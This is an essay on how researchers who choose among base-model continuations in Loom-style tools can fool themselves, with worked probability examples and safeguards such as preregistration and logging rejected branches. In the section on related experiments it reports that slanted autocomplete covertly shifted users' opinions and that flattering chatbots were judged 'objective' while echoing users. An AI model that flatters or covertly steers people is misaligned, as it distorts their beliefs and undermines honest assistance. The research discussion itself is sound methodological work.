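# Safeguards against self-confirmation when researchers select language model text

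## How selecting model text can confirm the selector's own idea

Some researchers explore ideas by having a language model write about them. They generate several versions of the next passage, keep the one they like best, and repeat from there until they have pages of text. The result can look like support for their original idea when they have simply kept the passages that supported it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Five safeguards might limit it: fixing prompts and rules before generating anything, logging every passage including the discarded ones, generating arguments against the idea, having someone else choose (or choosing blind), and showing the idea to people who saw none of the generation. How useful they are depends on how the text is produced and how much a person can influence it without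 writing any of it.

### Base models and Loom

A language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same starting text can give a different continuation each time.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, without the later training that makes a model act as an assistant. Most people use only assistants, but developers still release some base models. For example, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, from January 2026, is a snapshot of a model after 10 trillion tokens of text, before any training on instructions or rewards. Its developers intend it for research. Given the first half of a forum post, a base model produces the second half. If the first half argues for something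 false, the second half will usually argue for it too.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described an early writing interface built around this randomness that lets a writer explore many continuations of a story instead of one. The best-known such tool is Loom, made by a researcher who writes as janus. Loom stores a project as a tree. At a branch point, the user generates several continuations of the same text (siblings), reads them side by side, and acts as the curator by picking one to build on. The others stay in the tree as rejected branches.

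janus set out a working method in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay proposing that AI safety researchers work closely with base models while humans do all the steering. The name there is "manual iterative rejection sampling". janus generates N continuations, keeps one, and continues from it, usually branching again within a paragraph. N depends on how soon something good enough turns up: under five on average, but sometimes upwards of 100. janus writes very little by hand, often just half a sentence or a single word, and contributes mostly by choosing. The largest tree janus mentions runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. Someone who read that branch from end to end would see roughly 3% of the text in the tree.

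### How the choices get back into the model

The model computes its probabilities from the text the curator has kept, so rejected branches have no effect on what comes next. If the curator keeps a passage that asserts a claim, the model then predicts how a document asserting that claim would continue, and such documents usually go on to defend it. *Cyborgism* describes the same effect with errors, where a wrong answer in the text counts as evidence that more wrong answers should follow. The curator's preference therefore affects both which passage is kept and the probabilities behind the next batch, even though the model itself has not changed.

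janus's own history has an example. In 2020 janus was using GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and badly wanted an interface for branching text. A makeshift one soon showed up to a dozen continuations at once. Around then the stories changed. Characters began working out how their world was being generated, and one branch produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", an interface much like the one janus had in mind. At various points janus was almost convinced that the company had swapped in a stronger model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true. janus credits "the bits of selection I injected", while adding that the manual format came as a surprise, so the model supplied a good deal as well.

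This is one person's recollection, and the essay says that much of the evidence for its approach is anecdotal. Still, the mistake is worth noticing because a very experienced curator nearly credited the model with something that the curator's own choices had largely caused.

### An invented project

In a made-up example, a researcher suspects that training a model to agree with users also makes it worse at finding errors in proofs. The researcher writes the opening of an essay about this and gives it to a base model. At each of 30 branch points, the model writes six continuations and the researcher picks one, so the essay includes 30 of the 180 continuations and leaves out 150.

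Selection bits are one way to measure the researcher's contribution. A choice among N equally likely siblings adds log2(N) bits, so a choice among six adds about 2.58 bits, and thirty such choices add about 77.5. That is as much information as the answers to 77 yes-or-no questions, even though the researcher may have typed nothing since the opening. The total is an upper limit on how far the choices steered the essay towards the claim. The researcher surely used some of the bits to select for good prose and relevance to the subject, and a curator who rolled a die at every branch point would contribute nothing of their own to the text.

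How easily can the researcher find agreement? Say that one continuation in ten supports the claim by chance. The probability that none of N siblings supports it is (1 − 0.1)^N, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^N

Suppose each continuation independently has a 10% chance of supporting the researcher's idea. The chance that at least one of N continuations supports it is 47% for N = 6 and 88% for N = 20, and it is a near certainty at N = 100, the top of janus's range. With N = 6, a researcher who takes a supporting continuation whenever there is one should expect about 14 supporting passages over 30 branch points, compared with about three in an uncurated run of the same length.

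Those figures are based on a constant rate of one in ten. They understate the risk of self-confirmation, because kept passages raise the rate. If it rises to three in ten, six siblings will include at least one that supports the researcher's idea 88% of the time, about as often as twenty siblings did at the original rate.

People also stop looking once they find what they wanted. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people revising prompts over-generalised from single outputs. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure. One of the 13 researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another.

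### What a kept passage is worth as evidence

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A supporting passage in an essay is evidence for a claim to the extent that the passage is more likely to appear there if the claim is true than if it is false. If the researcher would have found and kept such a passage either way, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. The passage is then almost no evidence for the claim, however persuasive it is.

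Selecting model text can quickly confirm the selector's own idea, even when the text tracks the truth. Suppose 20% of continuations would support the idea if it were true, and 10% would if it were false.

| Siblings at the branch point | At least one supports the claim, if true | At least one supports the claim, if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 67% |
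| 6 | 74% | 47% | 1.57 | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 50% |

If the researcher generates twenty siblings and none supports the claim, that is evidence of more than ten to one against it. Under heavy selection, failing to find support is far more informative than finding it. A researcher who saves only the finished essay loses the record of those failures.

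Across the whole project the gap between the two readings gets very large. Take an essay with 14 supporting passages out of 30. Someone who believes it is an uncurated run, and applies the same 20% and 10%, gets odds of about 2,500 to 1 in favour of the claim. Someone who knows there were six siblings at every point, and that the researcher took a supporting one whenever possible, gets about 140 to 1 against. If the claim were true, the researcher should have managed about 22. (Both sums treat the branch points as independent, which the feedback through the context rules out, so no real project could do them this neatly.)

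Even the 20% figure was generous, because a base model's output reflects what people have written, not experiments on proof checking. If nobody with any knowledge of the answer has written about this question, the ratio is close to 1 before any selection starts.

Selected text can still be a source of ideas. Suppose one continuation suggests that an agreeable model will miss more errors when the user says the proof is their own work. The researcher can test this, and the result will not depend on how many other continuations they discarded. The same is true of an argument that a reader can check step by step. janus describes using GPT-3 mainly for this kind of open-ended exploration, mostly in ways that deliberately exploit the model's tendency to make things up. Such exploratory work needs no safeguard until somebody makes a claim. Confirmatory work tests an idea that is already fixed, and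 the problem arises when a researcher treats exploratory text as support for that idea, for instance by reporting that the model "kept coming back to" it, or just by feeling surer of it than before.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A researcher who knows all this and resolves to choose fairly may still choose unfairly, because psychological studies suggest that people are poor judges of their own fairness.

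People see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. *The bias blind spot* (2002) reports this pattern in surveys where people compared themselves with the average American, classmates and fellow airport travellers. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how a bias could have produced that rating, but insisted the rating was accurate and objective.

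Those participants may have thought that the description didn't apply to them. Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) removed that possibility in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*. They had people rate paintings, or judge a test they had just been told they had failed, and gave some of them an openly one-sided method, such as concentrating on the test's weaknesses. These people rated the method as relatively biased and made biased judgements with it, but still described themselves as relatively objective. In the last experiment, participants also predicted how biased the method would make them, yet after using it they saw themselves as more objective than before. Of all the research on people, this comes closest to the case of a curator who knows that picking passages that suit their own view is one-sided but trusts the resulting essay anyway.

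In surveys, scientists also rate themselves more favorably than their peers. In *Biases in ecological research*, Zvereva and Kozlov (2021) report answers from 301 ecologists, nearly all of whom said they knew that bias matters in science. The ecologists rated the impact of bias as "high" almost three times less often for their own studies than for other people's studies in the same field, and as "negligible" seven times more often. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden about good research practice in general. About 44% rated themselves above their peers, and under 1% rated themselves below.

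Surveys like these cannot show which individuals are wrong, and ecologists who volunteer for a questionnaire about bias may be more careful than most. Zvereva and Kozlov also cite a measurement from Kozlov's earlier work that is harder to dismiss. Researchers estimated insect damage to plants, once while deliberately trying to be unbiased and once without knowing which samples they were looking at. Their estimates were much higher when they tried to be unbiased than when they didn't know which samples they had. Knowledge may help a little, since early-career ecologists, more of whom had learned about bias at university, had a weaker blind spot than senior ones. But *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, a 2025 review, describes mixed findings on whether people apply training about bias once they are back in the field.

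The most relevant experiments with language models concern autocomplete. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. Participants wrote short essays on contested subjects, including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). As some of them typed, a model suggested phrases of about 24 words that the experimenters had slanted towards one side.

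In the first experiment, people who wrote with the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading a plain list of the same arguments before writing had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the team warned some participants about the slant beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Most people who received the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Similarly, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that people often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots were merely echoing the users' views.

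The experimenters chose the slant for these participants, whereas a curator supplies it, and the team measured attitudes only over the short term. Despite these important differences, two of the results probably apply to curators. Being told about the slant did not protect participants from it, so knowing about selection may not protect a curator either. The suggestions also affected participants without being accepted, so the text a curator rejects may have an effect too. After ten or fifteen choices that favour the claim, whole batches from the base model will lean towards it, and the curator reads all six continuations in each batch, including the five that never reach the essay.

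### What kinds of evidence there are

The most direct evidence about the five safeguards would come from experiments on curated generation itself. Curators would work with or without a safeguard on claims whose truth the experimenters already know, and the experimenters would compare how often each group became confident in something false. No such trial of any of the five has come to light. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) says the broader question of how far people reinforce their own confirmation bias through language models "remains largely unexplored". The user studies by Reif and colleagues come fairly close, although their participants had no ideas of their own to protect. In three studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people compared many outputs at once, either in a list or merged into a graph. The graph helped them judge how varied the outputs were, and the list was better for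 finer differences.

Tests on other uses of language models are the next closest evidence. These include the autocomplete experiments and work on agreeable chatbots, such as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which treats flattery as a bias in which data people see. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* is less closely related, because it used a classifier and nobody selected its output. Participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgements more biased.

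The third kind of evidence comes from human science, where researchers have compared blind with unblinded measurement, as in the plant-damage study, and planned with unplanned analysis. These comparisons often involve real research and real errors, so they are the strongest of the three within their own field. They apply less well here because a damaged leaf stays the same however the scientist scores it, while a base model's next six continuations depend on what the curator has just kept.

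## Fixing prompts and rules before generating

After exploring an idea with a base model, a researcher who wants to test it can settle every choice in the test before generating more text. Scientists call this preregistration. They make a dated record of the hypothesis, method and analysis before the results exist, usually on a public website such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. Anyone can then check whether they changed the hypothesis to suit the results.

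The researcher first explores generated text without any rules. When an idea seems worth testing, they write it down as a claim that could be false. They then fix the exact prompt, the model checkpoint (one saved version of a model), the sampling settings, the number of continuations, the rules for stopping and selecting, and the result that would count against the claim. No text from the exploration counts as part of the test.

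### A form for the invented project

The researcher with the essay about agreeable models wants to report that the base model "kept coming back to" the idea that such models miss errors in proofs. The essay can't show this because the researcher made 30 choices in producing it, but a test without any selection could. The form for that test might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The base model writes that training for agreement harms error-finding more often than it writes this about an unrelated kind of training |
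| Main prompt | "We trained a language model to agree with its users, then counted the errors it found in 100 mathematical proofs. Compared with the original model, it found" |
| Control prompt | The same, with "to write shorter answers" in place of "to agree with its users" |
| Model | Exact name of the checkpoint, and a hash (a fingerprint of the file) |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; 100 tokens per continuation |
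| Number and stopping rule | 200 continuations of each prompt, generated once; no replacements |
| Selection criterion | None: every continuation counts |
| Labelling | "Fewer", "not fewer" or "unclear", going by the first comparison in the text |
| Result that supports the claim | "Fewer" is at least 15 percentage points more common after the main prompt |
| Result that counts against it | The gap is under 5 points, or runs the other way |
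| Anything in between | Report as inconclusive |
| Earlier attempts | 16 openings, one model, 180 continuations in the exploratory essay |

The control prompt is needed because a base model might write "fewer" after any kind of training, perhaps because people like to write about training that backfired. If both prompts really produced "fewer" about half the time, a gap of 15 points in the predicted direction would appear by chance roughly once in 700 tests. Other thresholds would also work, as long as the researcher chooses them before generating any text.

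A positive result would show only what this base model tends to write. To find out whether agreeable models miss more errors, the researcher has to train one and count the errors it finds. The researcher can use the same form for that experiment, with a fixed set of proofs in place of the 400 continuations.

### Why freezing the prompt alone does little

In the essay project, fixing only the prompt would leave most of the problem in place, even though the prompt is the only part the researcher writes. Suppose the researcher would otherwise have tried 16 openings and kept the one that worked best. That choice adds at most 4 selection bits, while the thirty choices among six siblings add 77.5. Fixing the opening therefore removes only about a twentieth of the total.

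This comparison slightly understates the prompt's influence, because a slanted opening can raise the rate of supporting passages throughout the essay. But even if a curator starts from a neutral opening, keeping one supporting passage makes the text slanted from the next branch point onwards.

Researchers also need to fix the number of continuations in advance. A curator who can generate another batch whenever one disappoints will almost certainly find support for what they already believe eventually. The number of full runs needs to be fixed for the same reason, since someone who follows a frozen plan five times and reports the best essay is still selecting among outputs.

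Selection criteria vary greatly in how much they leave to the curator's judgment. "Keep the first sibling that ends on a complete sentence" leaves nothing to it, while "keep the most interesting continuation" leaves almost everything, and a curator who believes the claim will probably find support for it interesting. Even an openly biased rule is useful if the researcher records it and sticks to it, because readers can then correct for it, as in the earlier calculation of odds against the claim.

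The safest approach for a confirmatory test is to select nothing, as in the form above. But uncurated runs may drift off topic, so a researcher who needs longer text may have to let someone select. In that case, it matters what that person knows about the claim.

### How many choices there are

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers experiments that use language models in place of human participants, for example in economic games. It lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that can distort a result, including which model to use, how to word the prompt, how to handle refusals and which runs to report. Several apply directly to a curator, such as how much context to give, how many samples to draw, whether to leave pilot studies unreported, and whether to pick a base or fine-tuned model according to which gives the expected result.

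Vaccaro argues that experiments with language models are unusually easy to steer toward a desired result. Experiments on people also leave researchers many choices, but trying them all would cost too much. Standard tests of machine learning systems are cheap to repeat, but their questions and scoring are fixed. With a language model, the researcher has many choices, and each new attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Loom users are even more exposed to this risk because they routinely make new attempts.

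Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter in an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier (the anchor) pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, combining nine models, three system prompts (instructions that set the model's role), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules about outliers. Each version produced an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

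A researcher could therefore pick three models from three companies, report that all of them anchor the way people do, and appear to have checked the result carefully. The simulation shows that a researcher who already had an answer in mind could have found a respectable experiment to support it. It does not test whether preregistration would have helped, and Vaccaro takes no position on whether language models really show anchoring.

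Vaccaro proposes a template similar to the form above but longer. Researchers copy in the prompt word for word, since small changes in wording or formatting can change the output. If they plan to vary the prompt, they list every variant beforehand and report the results of all of them. They can also plan in stages, as long as they write down the rule for each change in advance. In one example, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

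The most useful field for a curator is the history of pilot tests, where researchers state how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but they may also have picked the one that gave the answer they expected. Readers can only take this into account if they know about the other prompts. For a Loom user, the whole exploratory tree is a pilot, so a complete entry could include thousands of continuations.

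Vaccaro also answers two objections to preregistration. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that it has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many versions people try. Others think publishing the code is enough, but Vaccaro responds that readers who rerun the final experiment learn nothing about earlier attempts.

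### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Disclosure depends on researchers' honesty and memory, and ordinary preregistration has a further weakness when the model is already public. A psychologist who registers a plan before collecting data cannot have seen the participants' answers, but a researcher with a public base model can run the prompt a hundred times in private, adjust it until the results look right, and then register it. Even an honest researcher will often have a fair idea of what the model will write.

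Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant, then reporting only that one. The researcher refines the procedure on current models and registers it, along with a description of the future models that would qualify, then runs the test on the first qualifying model to come out. Nobody can have tuned a prompt against that model, because it did not exist when the procedure was registered. The description has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families, setting conditions such as a price limit or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears or a model gives too many unusable answers.

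Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, language models labelled 100 peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them, so none were by AI. The researchers called a procedure hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI. In the second task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. An imaginary researcher wanted to show that a diet programme had worked by the second day. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs, so a procedure counted as hacked if it judged the second day lower in at least 53% of them.

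The team wrote 11 configurations for each task. In one, they suggested that the second day was a follow-up on which people might have made healthier substitutions. In others, they added worked examples, changed the sampling settings, or gave the model ten items at once. They ran every configuration on 20 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026. Whenever a configuration produced a false result on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

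On the next model, 17 of the 23 peer review hacks (73.9%) and 32 of the 44 food diary hacks (72.7%) failed. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

These percentages are easy to misread, because most configurations fail on most models anyway. In the diary task, about 24% of usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% line, so a configuration picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time. The hacks failed 73% of the time. Finding a configuration that worked on one model therefore gave the imaginary researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is the protocol's purpose. In the peer review task, only about 12% of usable combinations crossed the 3% line, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so a researcher who had tuned a prompt kept some of the advantage.

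The 53% threshold is also lenient. Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small manipulations, and they note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that level. Many of the others may have been noise rather than effects of the prompt.

The team also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before, and six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20. Nobody could have tuned this part of the study in advance, but seven cases is a very small sample.

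Several stress tests gave the imaginary researcher better strategies, such as registering the configuration with the highest false result on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far. Both strategies still failed at least 60% of the time. With models from only one company, the blocking rate was at least 50%, although some of these samples were very small. Changing the threshold for a hack made little difference unless it was very low.

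To check that the safeguard didn't block real effects, the team also planted some in the diary data. They resampled the pairs so that the second day was lower in anywhere from 55% to 95% of them. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat run on the same model did.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the team registered still allowed at least one hack, which is all a determined researcher needs. Someone could also register many plans and report whichever succeeds. Registries try to discourage this by blocking near-duplicates or by making every plan public after a delay.

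### What a curator with one base model can do

For someone starting on a random day during the study, the median wait for the next model was 10.3 days. This short wait depended on four companies releasing chat models in quick succession. A curator who works with one base model, perhaps after months of learning how it writes, can't rely on such frequent releases. If the developer does release another base model, the single-company results suggest that protection could be weaker than the headline figures indicate.

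Thomas and colleagues also tested only tasks with two possible answers, and they leave free-form text to future work. A program can count the labels "AI" and "Human", but somebody has to decide whether a passage in an essay supports a claim, which is another opportunity for bias. A new model does not help if the curator still chooses freely among its continuations, because choosing one of six continuations thirty times will steer a new model just as it would an old one. The curator would also need uncurated runs.

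An easier version might suit people who mainly want to avoid fooling themselves. The curator registers the form, then runs it on an existing base model they have never used, preferably from another developer. Outsiders would have less reason to trust the result, since a dishonest curator could have tried the model in secret. But an honest curator would not have to wait for a new release to test the prompt on a model they had not tuned it to. There is no known test of this version. Two base models trained on much the same text could also share a bias, so agreement between them would not be strong evidence that the claim is true.

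### The case for not running such tests at all

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, take a stricter view. They use "prompt-hacking" for tweaking prompts to get the outputs one wants, and coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for systematically changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis the researcher already holds. They recommend preregistering prompts and recording every later change, but they think it is more important to ask whether to use a language model at all. They argue that, unlike a statistical test, which is a neutral tool even when misused, a language model has biases from its training data, so even correct use cannot guarantee a valid result. They therefore advise against using language models for most data analysis.

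This opinion paper reports no experiment and concerns data analysis rather than curated text. Its advice seems too strong as a general rule, because researchers can sometimes check a model's labels against known answers, as Thomas and colleagues did. But the advice is close to right for a curator, because a base model's output is not evidence about how well real models check proofs, however many fields are frozen.

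### The record in human science

Preregistration has a much longer history in research on people, where the evidence is mixed and observational. In all the comparisons below, researchers chose whether to preregister, so any difference may come from the kind of researcher who preregisters or the kind of study.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone collects data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 standard psychology papers. They think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

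Ordinary preregistration looks much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration, excluding registered reports. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be chance. The clear differences were in planning. The median preregistered study had 216 participants, against 116 for the others, and 55% of preregistered studies calculated how many participants they needed, against 23%.

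The near tie in positive results might hide a real difference. Van den Akker and colleagues matched results to registered hypotheses in the preregistered studies, but in the others they had to count nearly every result in the paper, including many that were not the main point. They also warn that researchers who preregister may be more junior or more conscientious, and they do not claim that preregistration caused the differences they found.

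These two studies may indicate that the journal's role in a registered report matters a great deal. Reviewers examine the plan, and the authors have less to gain from a positive result because the journal has already accepted the paper. A curator who fills in a form without a journal's involvement has no reviewers and just as much to gain from a positive result.

The amount of detail in the plan also seems to matter. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials in leading economics journals. One of their methods compared how many results fell just above and just below the threshold for significance, since an excess just above it suggests p-hacking. Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had a detailed analysis plan. Preregistration alone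 was not associated with less p-hacking, but preregistration with an analysis plan was, at least around the usual 5% threshold. The trials were randomised, but the economists chose whether to write a plan, and Brodeur and colleagues accept that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory.

Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies from *Psychological Science* against their preregistrations. In two, the researchers had followed the plan exactly, and in one they had disclosed every change. In the other 24, they had failed to fully disclose at least one change, most often to the analysis or the rules for excluding data. These findings are less damning than they sound because some changes came from reviewers' suggestions, the researchers thought some details too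 trivial to report, and the studies date from 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to psychology.

Claesen and colleagues had to drop another 11 plans before they could check anything. In four cases they could not tell which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the analysis or the sample size. A curator can avoid this by keeping a single dated version of the form and listing every departure from it in the write-up.

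In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that even if everyone followed a perfect plan, researchers could still register a design that favours the answer they want. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". It is possible because results often depend on small design decisions, and experienced researchers can guess which decisions favour which answer. In a drug trial, for instance, the drug may look better against a plain sugar pill than against a placebo that imitates its side effects.

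Maziarz is mainly worried about whole fields, where competing teams each register a design that they hope will produce something new, but the same problem could easily affect a single curator. After reading a thousand continuations, a curator has a good sense of where different openings lead, and may commit to a slanted one without noticing. Vaccaro's pilot history would reveal some of this, and running the test on a new model would make the curator's experience less useful. The control prompt also helps, because any slant in the shared wording affects both counts.

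### Whether fixed prompts destroy exploration

The rules apply only once the researcher decides to test a claim, and many sessions will never reach that point. Until then, curators who worry that the rules would ruin what they like about base models can still decide what to keep passage by passage and explore unplanned branches, where the best ideas often turn up.

Mellor, Corker and Whaley, in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, defend both tests and open-ended research, and object only to confusing one with the other. Researchers can make this mistake in either direction, and applying the methods of a test to an open-ended question wastes a great deal of time.

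Experience with registered reports suggests that researchers can follow a plan and still make discoveries. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that researchers who use registered reports must keep to the plan but may add exploratory analyses afterwards. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a neuroscience review, describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The ratings cover only finished papers, so they don't account for ideas that researchers dropped because of a plan.

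If something better turns up halfway through a test, the researcher finishes the registered runs, reports them, and follows the new idea in a separate exploratory tree. If that idea seems worth testing, the researcher fills out a new form for it. The main drawbacks are the delay and the tedium of finishing a test that is no longer interesting. Researchers may also have to report an analysis they now consider a poor choice. Vaccaro accepts this drawback, and lets them depart from the plan or add a better analysis as long as they say so.

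## Logging the whole tree, including rejected branches

Most of a Loom project happens before anyone registers a test. The essay about agreeable models came out of 30 unplanned choices, and someone who has only the essay can't see what the researcher rejected. A log keeps the rejected branches, with enough detail for another person to reconstruct each choice. Because logging leaves the researcher free to explore, it is probably the easiest of the five safeguards to adopt. It is also easy to overrate, since it only helps if somebody reads the saved tree.

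### What to record

| Field | Entry for each continuation |
|---|---|
| Parent | The passage it continued, its siblings, and the batch it arrived in |
| Full context | The exact text the model received |
| Model and settings | Checkpoint, temperature, length limit and anything else that affects sampling |
| Time | When the model generated it, and when the curator chose |
| Outcome | Kept, rejected, or kept and later abandoned |
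| Reason | A few words, entered before the next batch appears |
| Human edits | The original text and the edited text, including cuts |

Logging the full context for each passage is useful because, in long projects, the tree alone often doesn't show which text the model received. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and janus usually works on texts too long to fit, so far down a branch the model receives only part of what came before.

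Recording which batch each passage came from matters when a researcher keeps generating until something is good enough. Suppose a branch point has twelve sibling passages and the researcher kept the twelfth. Its position is uninformative if all twelve arrived together. But if they arrived in four batches of three, the researcher rejected three batches before stopping, and an auditor will want to know what those nine passages had in common.

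Shortening a continuation is also a form of selection, and cuts are the easiest edits to overlook. In the first months with GPT-3, janus would retry, shorten or edit continuations that damaged the parts of a story worth protecting. If a continuation reads "the agreeable model found 12 fewer errors, although the gap vanished when we repeated the test", and the researcher keeps only the words before the comma, the essay gains a supporting passage even though the full sentence gave no support. Readers can discover this only by seeing the original text.

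### What Loom-type tools save

Before Loom, janus kept alternative branches in linked Google Docs, which multiplied too fast to manage, and then copied outputs by hand into a tree in another app. A commenter on *Cyborgism* had used git, a version control system for code. Loom-type tools save branches automatically. Loom stores each tree as a JSON file, a plain-text format that a short script can read. It can also save an edited passage as a new sibling, which preserves the original. Some browser-based tools keep the tree in the browser's storage, so users should export it regularly.

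Tools for writers also let them tidy the tree, which damages it as a log. webloom, which began as a modified copy of Loom, lets users delete a passage with everything below it or move it to a new parent, according to its entry in Pkg Stats, a directory of software packages. Deleting a passage removes material an auditor needs. Moving one is less obvious but nearly as bad, because the tree then places it under text that the model was not continuing when it generated the passage.

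A researcher can avoid both problems by exporting a dated copy after each session and leaving the copies unchanged. The reasons will probably need a separate spreadsheet, with one row for each branch point.

### Reading the log of the invented project

Once the essay is finished, a rater who doesn't know which continuations the researcher kept reads all 180 and marks whether each one supports the claim. Suppose 54 of the 180 support it (30%), including 24 of the 30 that the researcher kept (80%).

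If the researcher had been indifferent to the claim, each choice would have been like drawing one of the six siblings at random. The expected number of supporting passages in the essay would then be 54/6 = 9, with a standard deviation of at most

√(30 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.5

The actual 24 is six standard deviations above that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researcher's choices favoured the claim, though not necessarily on purpose. The supporting passages may have been better written or closer to the subject. To check, an auditor can read the reasons in the log and ask a second rater to judge the prose of all the siblings without considering the claim.

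The comparison also misses something, which becomes visible when the auditor splits the tree into thirds.

| Branch points | Continuations that support the claim | Expected among those kept, if indifferent | Actually kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 1 | 5 |
| 11–20 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 3 | 9 |
| 21–30 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 5 | 10 |

In the first third, the researcher kept five times as many supporting passages as an indifferent curator would have. In the last third, it was only twice as many. By branch point 21, the model was continuing a text to which the researcher had already added 14 supporting passages, so even random selection from then on would have made half of the final third supportive. Someone who audited only the end of the tree might miss this earlier influence and conclude that the researcher had a mild preference and that most of the support came from the model.

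The overall figure of 30% mixes what the model wrote near the opening with what it wrote after a lot of steering, so it is not the model's own rate of support. Comparing kept passages with their siblings detects biased selection at each branch point, but it can't measure how much earlier choices changed the passages the model generated later.

Support might have risen even if nobody had chosen between branches, because the opening argues for the claim and essays tend to get more definite as they go on. The rise from 10% to 50% therefore doesn't prove that the choices increased support.

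### Uncurated runs as a baseline

To find out how often unselected runs reach the claim, the researcher gives the same model the original opening 200 times, with the same settings, and lets each run continue to the length of the finished essay. Before reading any of the runs, the researcher and the rater agree on what counts as reaching the claim. If 12 of the 200 runs reach it, the rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 10%.

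It is now hard to defend saying that the model "kept coming back to" the idea, because 94% of the runs never reached it. But the model does reach it unaided about once in 17 runs, so the idea did not come only from the researcher. Someone who read whole runs until one reached the claim would have needed about 17 of them. That is roughly four selection bits, a small part of the 77.5 that the researcher's choices could have added. If none of the 200 runs had reached the claim, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%, and the essay's conclusion would be almost entirely a result of selection.

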